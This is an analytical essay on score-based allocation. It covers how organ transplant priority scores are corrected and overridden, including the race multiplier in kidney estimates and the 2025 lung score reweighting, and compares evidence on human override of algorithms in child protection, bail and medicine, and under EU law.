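Kidney patients can start to accumulate waiting time before dialysis, once their estimated kidney function falls to 20 on a scale where healthy adults score around 100. Laboratories calculate the estimate from creatinine. The formulas in common use multiplied the result by a fixed number for Black patients, 1.159 in a widely used 2009 version, because the developers had found that Black participants in their studies had, on average, better kidney function than others with the same creatinine.

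A Black patient whose estimate is 18 without the multiplier would have an estimate of 20.9 with it, which is too high to start accruing waiting time. The unadjusted estimate would have to fall to 17.3. A patient whose function drops by 2 points a year would take about 16 months to go from an unadjusted 20 to 17.3 and would lose that much waiting time. One whose disease progresses more slowly would lose more. Because waiting time provides most of the points in kidney allocation, the loss would lower the patient's priority until the transplant.

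In 2021 a task force of the two main American kidney organizations recommended a new equation for estimating kidney function without race. The OPTN banned race-based estimates the next summer, but the ban did not help patients who had already joined the list late. In January 2023 the OPTN gave every kidney program a year to search its records for Black candidates who would have qualified earlier under a race-free estimate, and to ask the OPTN to move their waiting-time start to an earlier date. Programs also had to tell their patients about the rule.

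Lauran Neergaard reported for the Associated Press in April 2024 that more than 14,300 people had regained an average of two years of waiting time, and that more than 2,800 of them had since received a kidney. One of them, Jazmin Evans, learned after four years of waiting that she should have joined the list in 2015 instead of 2019. Many of the 2,800 would have received a kidney eventually, so the figure doesn't show how many transplants the correction caused. The correction also moved other patients, who had benefited from the error, down the list.

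This correction did need paperwork, because the computer had no record of a patient's kidney function from years before. Unlike with an exception, the center had a duty to look for that evidence. The correction still worked best for people who had seen a doctor early, because someone who first learned of kidney failure in an emergency room had no old blood test to prove that their waiting time should have started sooner.

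### Exceptions to one part of a score

A center seeking a liver exception requests a single number, such as 25 points, so the request doesn't show which part of the formula the center thinks is wrong. For lungs, by contrast, OPTN's *Lung Review Board Guidance* lets a center request a higher score for urgency, expected survival after transplant, biological disadvantage or patient access without changing the others.

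For pulmonary hypertension, the guidance suggests asking for the national 90th percentile on both survival scores. The OPTN divides children under 12 into two levels of urgency. To move a child up to the first level, the center requests 7.6292% of the points for waiting-list survival, which came to 1.91 points when that component was worth 25. The center has no reason to request more points for survival after transplant, because children at both levels already get the same number.

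An exception request for one component of the score commits the center to a claim that a reviewer can check. If the center says that the patient is unusually hard to match, the reviewer can check the patient's blood type, height and antibodies and disregard any account of sudden deterioration. The OPTN can also count requests by component. Repeated urgency requests for one disease would suggest that the urgency formula misjudges that disease, and statisticians would know which part to refit. A doctor who simply wants a higher total can still pick whichever component is easiest to argue, so the choice of component doesn't show why the center made the request.

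The OPTN corrected one component of the score for all patients within months of introducing it. Patients with type O blood were having trouble getting lungs, so in September 2023 the OPTN changed how many points each blood type earned but kept the total weight on biology the same. ISHLT, the international professional society for heart and lung transplantation, complained that the public had only 14 days to comment.

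*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the first studies of the lung score, reports more transplants, fewer deaths on the list, and better access for women and short patients. Type O patients and those with many antibodies were still at a disadvantage. The lung committee met on October 14, 2025, to prepare a plan for helping type O patients, and two days later the board gave it a different problem to work on (OPTN, 2025).

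### Five weeks to reweight the lung score

The board wanted a lung score that would lead OPOs to skip fewer patients. Favoring patients near the donor seemed the simplest way to do this, because the score gave placement efficiency only 10% of the points at the time.

HRSA argued that OPOs had followed the list less often since the new score arrived in 2023. OPTN (2025) recorded on October 30 that the number of transplant programs represented among the first 25 patients on a typical match run had risen from about 8 to 15, and that OPOs skipped patients more often when more programs were involved. An OPO representative said reaching the 20th patient could take more than 11 hours. HRSA also noted that compliance had fallen most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the score had changed allocation a great deal, and less in the West, where it had changed little. This regional pattern is HRSA's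 best evidence, because a general decline in discipline among OPOs would not produce it.

Committee members noticed that most of the skipping happened within the first 25 patients, before an OPO could have spent many hours on the telephone. HRSA replied that OPOs might be steering lungs to those likely to accept them because they expected a long night of calls, and one of its staff called the practice a possible "learned behavior." If so, a modest change in the score would probably not stop it. The committee preferred to have the OPTN's membership committee deal with the small number of OPOs responsible for most cases. It also wanted the OPTN to switch on new offer filters, which the board had approved but the White House budget office had not yet cleared.

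At the next meeting, summarized by OPTN (2025), HRSA said the change was meant to comply with the National Organ Transplant Act. One member asked whether anyone could model how much a new formula would improve compliance, and was told that human behavior is too unpredictable for that. The simulations could therefore estimate the change's harm to patients but not its effect on compliance.

On November 17, the committee looked at three ways of awarding points for distance. Under the existing score, the first 25 patients came from 16 programs. OPTN (2025) gives these results for the three methods.

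| Distance scale | Weight proposed | Programs among first 25 patients | Deaths on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to 50% of the points between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles | 18% | 14 | Stable |
| Falls to 25% over the same distances | 15% | 14 | Slightly higher, within the margin of error |
| Full points up to 100 miles, then falls to 25% | 10% | 15 | Starting to rise |

Each option shortened the typical journey by about 100 nautical miles. But cutting the number of programs from 16 to 14 would undo only about a quarter of the increase since 2023, so the remedy was small if the number of programs caused the skipping.

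Staff of the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyzes the national data, also worried about short patients, who already got fewer transplants and were mostly women. A short patient with type O blood had both problems. The staff warned that giving distance more weight might increase skipping, since centers would look for other ways to get lungs for these patients.

HRSA answered that skipping had affected about 90% of patients on the waiting list and that the government could not tolerate the legal liability it created. The 90% figure includes everyone an OPO passed over, whether or not their doctors would have accepted the organ. HRSA also suggested checking the results after about two months. The registry's staff doubted that this was long enough to detect a change in deaths, which are so rare among lung patients that chance could hide it.

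All 12 members who voted wanted no change while they watched the trend. The vice chair then asked which option they would choose if the board insisted on a change. Nine picked the second scale at 15%, and three abstained. The board adopted that option three days later, 35 days after it had first raised the matter. OPTN acknowledged in its summary of the board meeting that lung skipping was by then approaching its level from before the 2023 score.

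The board used its emergency powers, which allowed it to ask for public comment after the change instead of before. The new weights did not take effect until May 7, 2026, 168 days after the vote. The comment period lasted 45 days, so the board could have held it first without delaying the new weights. HRSA had said in October that it would not tell the committee which policy to make, but in February OPTN (2026) described the vote as a response to an HRSA directive.

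### What a hard-to-match patient lost

OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* lists the old and new weights. The factors other than distance used to make up 90% of the points and now make up 85%, so each of their weights fell to 94.4% (85/90) of its old value. Blood type, antibodies and height went from 5 points each to 4.72, and urgency went from 25 to 23.61. The value of exceptions fell in the same proportion, so the exception that had been worth 1.91 points to a child is now worth 1.80.

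These losses look trivial. A patient with 5 points for blood type and height together would lose 0.28 of them. Neeraj Sinha, who works at an OPTN member institution and at first criticized the change, wrote in a public comment that the cuts probably mattered little because they left the other factors in the same proportion to each other.

That is true of the other factors, but each of them now counts for less relative to distance. Suppose patients A and B have the same score for everything except biology and distance. A is short and has type O blood, which earns A 4 more biology points than B. A's hospital is just under 1,000 nautical miles from the donor, and B's is very close to the donor. A patient at A's distance received about 70% of the distance points under the old scale, according to the committee's vice chair, and gets about 25% under the new one.

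| | Old score | 15% weight, old scale | 15% weight, new scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's lead for biology | 4.00 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| A's points for distance | 7.00 | 10.50 | 3.75 |
| B's points for distance | 10.00 | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| A's total lead over B | 1.00 | −0.72 | −7.47 |

A used to get the offer and now loses it to B by a wide margin. The proportional cut accounts for 0.22 points of the 8.47-point swing, and the change in how the score treats distance accounts for the rest. If the donor had been near A's hospital, A would have gained just as much. But few donors suit a hard-to-match patient, who therefore depends more than most on lungs from far away. A's center cannot ask the review board to offset the loss directly, because placement efficiency is the one component that allows no exceptions.

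### Objections after the fact

The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other patient groups wrote to HRSA and the OPTN in February to ask when the public would get a say and why the board had overridden the experts. OPTN (2026) opened the comment period on May 20. For about two weeks, a website fault hid any comment posted after May 22, until a board member asked about the missing comments. The OPTN attributed the fault to a page numbering error.

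The medical and surgical directors of the lung programs in California and Washington asked for the change to be revoked. They cited an analysis by Valapour and colleagues, which found that, after adjustment, West Coast centers already had about 30% fewer available donors than Midwestern centers. With the new weights, availability fell in every region and the gap between the best- and worst-placed centers more than doubled. The number of donated lungs is the same under either formula, so lower availability everywhere cannot mean fewer transplants everywhere. The wider gap is more serious because the lung score was supposed to reduce the effect of where a patient lives.

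ISHLT (2026) strongly opposed the change, citing a lack of evidence that it was needed or likely to work. It argued that skipping rises whenever the OPTN shares organs over longer distances, as it did with livers in 2020 and kidneys in 2021, and that the composite score was not the cause. This argument partly supports HRSA's position, because giving more weight to distance means sharing organs less widely. ISHLT had a stronger point when it asked why the change was an emergency, since lung skipping had already fallen. It also suspected that the board wanted to satisfy HRSA so that work on new scores for other organs could resume, and the board's own summary mentions this as part of the discussion.

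Other comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* described patients the modeling had overlooked. Vikram Pattanayak, who directs a tissue-matching laboratory, could find no modeling of patients with many antibodies. Donna Appell of the Hermansky-Pudlak Syndrome Network explained that people with this rare disease often need platelet transfusions, which cause such antibodies, and that once their lungs scar, only a transplant can prolong their lives. LifeLink of Florida, an OPO whose executive director sits on the OPTN's board, accepted that the board could overrule its committee but asked the board to explain why it had.

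In defense of the change, Sinha argued that a score that rewards extreme illness gives centers a reason to list very sick patients and keep them alive on machines, and that more weight on distance weakens that incentive. More people might die on the list at first, but patients might live longer overall if they received lungs at an earlier stage of illness. Nobody has tested this, and it was not the board's reason for acting.

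Nearly 350 people had used the Lung Transplant Foundation's template to object before the July 3 deadline. Template letters show how strongly a community feels, but they add little evidence. The comments did not lead to a quick decision, and neither OPTN's July agenda (OPTN, 2026) nor its August agenda included a vote on lungs. The emergency measure expires 12 months after its effective date unless the board adopts or replaces it. If that date is the day the new weights took effect, the board has until May 2027.

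### Ten years to write the kidney rules

*Voices in the Code* (2022), by technology policy scholar David Robinson, describes how surgeons, kidney specialists, statisticians, patients and government lawyers spent about a decade arguing over the kidney allocation rules that took effect in December 2014.

An early proposal would have ranked patients largely by how many extra years of life a kidney would give them. This would have made good use of scarce kidneys but favored the young. At a public forum in Dallas in February 2007, Clive Grawe, a middle-aged man with an inherited kidney disease, spoke about what it would mean for patients like himself. The committee eventually dropped that formula. In 2011 it suggested giving most kidneys to patients within 15 years of the donor's age, and federal civil rights officials warned that this could be illegal age discrimination. The final version kept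 only a limited preference, under which the best 20% of kidneys go first to the 20% of adults with the longest predicted survival.

Robinson credits the OPTN with holding public hearings, publishing its drafts, having statisticians forecast who would gain and lose under each, and checking the results after the rules took effect. Patients could see whether they would lose their place under a formula before anyone used it, which lung patients could not do in 2025. Taking part was still hard, because a person who spends three days a week on dialysis cannot easily fly to Dallas, and the forecasts were difficult to follow without training.

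The delay was harmful because the OPTN made all the changes at once. Under the old rules, waiting time began when a patient joined the list, often long after starting dialysis, and Black patients tended to join later than white patients. Counting from the first day of dialysis was much less controversial than ranking people by predicted survival, but the OPTN didn't introduce it until the other changes were ready.

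In *New Kidney Allocation System Associated With Increased Rates of Transplants Among Black and Hispanic Patients*, Melanson, Hockenberry and colleagues (2017) measured transplant rates after the change. The gap between the monthly rates for Black and white patients narrowed by 0.29 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. If half of that narrowing came from more transplants for the roughly 30,000 Black patients on the list, they received about 500 more kidneys a year. Some of this increase was temporary, because people with many years of dialysis suddenly reached the top of the list, so the lasting effect was probably smaller. Even so, making the change five years earlier could have moved well over a thousand kidneys to the patients who had waited longest.

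Reviewers also missed an error during a decade of scrutiny. Under the 2014 rules, patients not yet on dialysis still began to accrue waiting time at an estimated kidney function of 20, and laboratories kept using a multiplier that raised the estimate for Black patients until the OPTN banned the practice in 2022.

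## Human override of AI and other algorithmic allocation

Courts and child protection agencies also use scores that staff can override. Researchers in those fields have run comparisons by giving the score to some officials and withholding it from others, which nobody has done for organ allocation. A few have also estimated what would have happened if officials had always followed the score.

### Which families to visit

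American child protection agencies are the closest comparison to organ allocation, because they receive more reports of abuse and neglect than they can investigate. A visit to one family takes time that another family might have needed more.

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomized trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings to review new child welfare reports and investigate about 30% of them. For a random selection of households, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the agency would remove the child from home within two years. The predicted chance was below 0.5% at a score of 1 and 48% at a score of 20. The score summarized the family's past contact with social services and left out the new report, which the team had just heard read aloud. Using the score was optional, but teams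 consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where they could.

The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. Those whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families than before and no more of the children with high scores. The teams seem to have used the score as a quick summary of the family's history, which left more time for the new report. Their notes mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes more often, and investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%.

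The evidence for less harm overall is weaker than it appears from the 21% figure. The main measure combined six kinds of hospital visit and fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them.

State law ruled out letting the score decide alone, so the researchers estimated what would have happened if it had. They gave the 30% of investigations to the children with the highest scores and assumed that no child suffered from losing a visit, which favored the score. Under realistic assumptions about how much a visit helps, the score still did no better than workers who could see it. It would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families.

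A milder rule would require a visit whenever the score is very high. Among children who scored 20 but got no visit, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when workers lacked the score and 0.1 above when they had it. The rule would therefore have caught many endangered children before workers could see the score, but far fewer afterward.

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has had a version of that rule since 2016. The highest scores lead to an investigation by default, but a supervisor may override this. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) found that before the tool was introduced, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children. The tool cut that gap by 3.3 points and roughly halved the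 gap in removals from home. False alarms and missed cases fell for both groups. Most of the narrowing came from high-risk reports, so the default probably mattered as well as the information the scores provided.

Critics of the Allegheny tool cite an estimate, reported by the Pulitzer Center, that the tool used alone would have recommended investigating two-thirds of Black children and about half of other children. Rittenhouse and colleagues object, fairly, that the county never meant the tool to be used alone. But if both findings are right, they also suggest that the supervisors' judgment was removing much of the disparity in the scores.

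In Allegheny, a technical fault showed staff some incorrect scores for a time, which accidentally tested whether they would notice mistakes. Rittenhouse and colleagues recount that staff were less likely to follow the score in those cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the study of that period, also found no racial difference in adherence that would have compounded earlier injustices. Staff could catch errors because they could look up the family's records themselves.

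Results elsewhere are less impressive. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) used about 130,000 observations from a western county whose computer system could show the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Workers with the score investigated fewer low-risk families, but their decisions about higher-risk families did not change. The effect was small and faded over time. Vaithianathan led the development of the Colorado tool, so independent replications would be valuable, although this result does little to promote the tool.

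### Judges who overrule bail scores

Bail is a weaker parallel to organ allocation because releasing one defendant before trial does not jail another. But bail studies have gone furthest in measuring whether individual decision-makers override algorithms well.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared judges' decisions with releasing the same share of defendants by risk score. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are arrested again. If only 14 of the 80 defendants with the lowest scores would have done so, releasing by score would have worked better. Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done, but cases were assigned to judges almost at random, so lenient judges had released the kind of people strict judges jailed. The researchers used this to estimate the missing outcomes.

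*Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (NBER, 2024) found that judges in one city overruled 18% of the pretrial recommendations based on an algorithmic score. They overruled 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the score had been followed at the same release rates. About 90% of judges did worse than the score, nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin when they departed from it, and about 10% did better than the score.

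The better and weaker judges had similar politics and years of experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the weaker judges gave more weight to race. The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for the next defendants fell by as much as 12 percentage points.

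A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict this. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 1,891 bail hearings. In about half of them, the judge saw a recommendation based on a risk score. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 24% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge more accurate, and the recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge.

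The trial involved only one judge, as Grimon and Mills point out, and that judge may have been better than most. The comparison also differed from that of Angelova and colleagues, who held strictness constant. In cases where the judge had no access to the recommendations, 36% of the recommendations were for cash bail, while the judge imposed it 25% of the time. A stricter rule causes more false alarms even if it ranks defendants well. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a large language model, which did worse than the judge, but a result from 2024 is weak evidence about current models.

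| Setting | Departures from the score | People with the score, compared with people alone | People with the score, compared with the score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado child protection | No recommendation to depart from | Fewer injuries | At least as good |
| Bail, mid-Atlantic city | 18% | Not measured | Worse for 90% of judges |
| Bail, Dane County | 24% | No detectable change | Better |

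A recommendation can also change decisions without giving the decision-maker new information. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) found that lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge, who can share the blame for it. If so, people may override too little when following the recommendation protects them from blame.

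*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes how judges in Virginia first adjusted their sentences to a risk score but later relied on it less. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report from the same research that when judges departed from the score, they tended to favor defendants who were married or employed and to give Black defendants longer sentences. Their review concludes that risk scores have so far had at most a modest effect on bail and sentencing decisions.

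### When doctors overrule a score

The best-known medical case concerns software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with chronic illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) showed that the software predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for need. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker at any given score. Removing that disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those flagged automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors helped decide who joined the program, but their decisions corrected only a small part of the bias.

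Those doctors saw one patient at a time and would not have seen the pattern in any single patient's record. Changing what the software predicted did far more to correct it than the doctors' discretion did. Similarly, adding points for women to MELD raised the scores of women whose centers had never requested an exception.

Evidence from other medical studies is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research on atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in which most departures from the treatment guidelines had no measurable justification. They also cite evidence that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they know more.

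### Whether oversight excuses bad algorithms

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green argues that these policies assume people can spot an algorithm's errors, though the evidence suggests they mostly cannot. The promise of oversight then makes it easier for agencies to adopt a flawed tool, and lets them and their vendors blame officials for missing its mistakes. Working conditions make errors even harder to catch. Reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases, Green told the *Financial Times*, as quoted by Hindi (2025), in *Green*.

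Courts have accepted the kind of reassurance that worries Green. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score whose workings were secret, as long as the score did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) describes an earlier Virginia case, *Brooks v. Commonwealth* (2004), in which a risk score had lengthened the recommended sentence and the trial judge seemed to favor the longer recommendation. The appeals court upheld the sentence because the judge had been free to ignore the recommendation. It did not ask how much the score had influenced the decision.

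Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their form of oversight works, and obtain public approval before adopting it.

The Colorado trial is the best evidence against the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. The workers had information that the score lacked, knew what the score left out, and discussed each case as a group. Green's proposal requires this sort of evidence and would allow oversight in such a setting, so the trial counts more against dismissing all human oversight than against Green's conclusion.

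*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives a different reason to keep overrides: data can be wrong and cases can be unusual. If a coordinator mistypes a patient's INR, someone needs the power to correct it, even if most overrides add nothing. This justifies a narrow power to fix particular errors more than general discretion.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges defer too much to scores. This answers people who fear that judges will follow scores blindly, but it only partly answers Green, because judges who depart from scores at random supervise them no better than judges who always follow them.

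None of these studies tests whether the promise of oversight helps bad tools survive. Two cases from transplantation give conflicting evidence. American liver boards could grant exceptions throughout the two decades in which MELD underrated women, and the exceptions did not fix the formula. But the UK's Transplant Benefit Score, which no doctor could override, underrated cancer patients for four and a half years, so removing the override did not force anyone to get the formula right.

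### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The organization using the system must give this job to people with the training and authority to do it. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 does not itself require proof that overrides improve decisions, the evidence Green wants.

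These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists, such as deciding who gets public benefits, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

Whether the Act covers organ allocation software depends first on whether the software counts as AI. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs and excludes those that only carry out rules written by people. A computer that applies a fixed MELD formula and a published order of priority probably falls outside it, even though statisticians derived the weights from data. The Act does not bind Britain, but the British score shows how hard the line is to draw. Narayanan and colleagues call it AI "in the sense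 that" its designers derived it by optimizing on data and it is too complex for doctors to work out in their heads. A reader replied that calling a standard survival model AI was itself misleading.

A machine-learning model that ranked patients for Eurotransplant would be much more likely to count. The Act's list includes AI for triage in emergency care and AI that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential services, including health care. Ranking people already on a waiting list does not clearly fit either description. If regulators treated the model as a medical device instead, the later date would probably apply.

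Article 22 of the EU's older General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions made by computer alone that seriously affect someone. If such a decision rests on consent or a contract, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result, and if national law authorizes it, that law must contain suitable safeguards. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it, so an organization cannot avoid the rule by adding an employee who nearly always agrees with the computer.

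When an organ is offered, a surgeon considers whether it suits the patient at the top of the list. But the patient in fifth place may drop to sixth without anyone considering the case. It seems unsettled whether that patient has been subject to a decision under Article 22.

### Machine learning in organ allocation

Most machine learning in transplantation so far is used to advise surgeons and does not change the order of the list. In 2023 UNOS gave American kidney programs a tool that predicts, when a kidney is offered, how long the patient might wait for a better one and what could happen to them in the meantime. British researchers are developing software called OrQA that rates donor organs from photographs. In both cases, surgeons can override the software through their existing freedom to accept or refuse an organ.

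Predicting deaths on the waiting list matters more, because the prediction could replace the score. Bertsimas, Kung and colleagues trained decision trees on American registry data in *Development and Validation of an Optimized Prediction of Mortality for Candidates Awaiting Liver Transplantation* (2019). In their simulation, ranking patients by the model's predictions led to about 418 fewer deaths a year than ranking them by MELD. The forecast benefit of MELD 3.0 was far smaller, though the simulations are not directly comparable.

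If the OPTN adopted such a model, centers would still need something like a review board for patients they thought had been scored wrongly, but the reviewers' job would be harder. A center can now argue that the five blood tests in MELD 3.0 miss the danger from a patient's bleeding. If the model used many more variables, the center and the reviewers might not know whether the score already reflected the bleeding, and an exception could count it twice.

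Predictions about which centers will accept an organ carry a different risk, because an OPO could use them to call the most likely centers first. This would save time, but it would mean skipping patients on the basis of a statistical prediction. A center predicted to refuse would get fewer offers and therefore fewer chances to show that the prediction was wrong. Offer filters reduce this problem when the center can change or remove them, because the patient's own doctors still decide which offers to go without.

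### Where the comparison with organs breaks down

Organ allocation systems have several advantages that an AI allocating other scarce goods would often lack. The table gives a rough judgment of how a typical public system that replaced its rules with a machine-learning model would compare.

| What organ systems usually have | Social housing | Welfare benefits | Intensive care beds |
|---|---|---|---|
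| Published formula with few inputs | No | No | No |
| Expert who can argue for the person | Rarely | Rarely | Yes |
| Outcomes recorded nationally | Partly | Partly | In some countries |
| A visible rival for the same item | Yes | No | Only when beds are full |
| Time for outside review | Yes | Yes | Rarely |

A published formula lets outsiders find mistakes. Narayanan and colleagues cite Sarah Meredith's use of an online calculator for the British liver score as evidence that even a complicated model can be understandable to the people it ranks. A housing authority could offer applicants the same kind of calculator without publishing the model's internal workings, though some people would use it to work out how to gain points.

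One model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to develop complications. These patients did have fewer complications in the data, but only because hospitals had sent them to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to allocate intensive care beds would have withheld the treatment that had reduced their complications. The developers' colleagues spotted the problem before anyone used the model. Such problems are much easier to spot when people can read a model's weights.

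Organ scores also tend to be better predictors, which leaves people less room to improve on them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review in which bail tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a measure similar to the c-index. The Colorado tool scored 0.76, and MELD 3.0 scores 0.869. The comparison is loose because these figures come from different populations and time spans. Still, poor results from liver exceptions do not show that a caseworker should defer to a much weaker score.

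The value of an override also depends on what the score predicts. MELD predicts death, which is reliably recorded and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the patient. The child protection tools predict whether an agency will remove a child, and bail tools often predict whether someone will be arrested. Both outcomes depend partly on how officials behave, so a model can reproduce officials' past biases and still look accurate. People who override such a model may be correcting for a poorly chosen outcome as well as a wrong prediction, but in a study that measures only accuracy, the override would count as a mistake.

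A liver candidate has a transplant team that knows the rules, writes the exception request and can call a reviewer, while someone refused a benefit usually has to argue alone against an office that holds the data. The staff who can override an algorithm also differ. Child protection staff, whom Grimon and Mills describe as often having limited experience and high turnover, are very different from a panel of transplant surgeons.

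Welfare benefits differ most from organ allocation because they have no match run. If a caseworker overrides a score to grant a payment, the money comes from a budget and no particular person drops a place. This makes each exception easier to defend, but nobody can trace who lost out when the money runs short. Housing is more like organ allocation, since each home goes to one household and the next applicant can be identified. Before reviewers approve an exception, an authority could show them the applicants who would drop a place, with their names removed.

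Intensive care has experts who could review an override and others competing for the same beds and ventilators, but there is seldom time for a review. A patient who needs a ventilator tonight can't wait up to a week for five reviewers to vote. The heart system promotes the patient first and reviews the request later. That would work less well in intensive care, because taking a bed away from a patient is much harder than moving them down a list. A hospital could instead have a second doctor from outside the treating team decide immediately, and review the pattern of decisions every month.

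The record-keeping would be the easiest part for agencies to copy. For each request, they would store the original score, the proposed change, the reason, the decision and what happened to the person afterward, including people whose requests they refused. They could also assign reviewers at random, as the American liver board does. Random assignment makes it harder for an applicant or an office to choose a friendly reviewer. It also creates the conditions Angelova and colleagues used to tell good judges from bad ones, so an agency with enough cases could find out which reviewers improve on the score.
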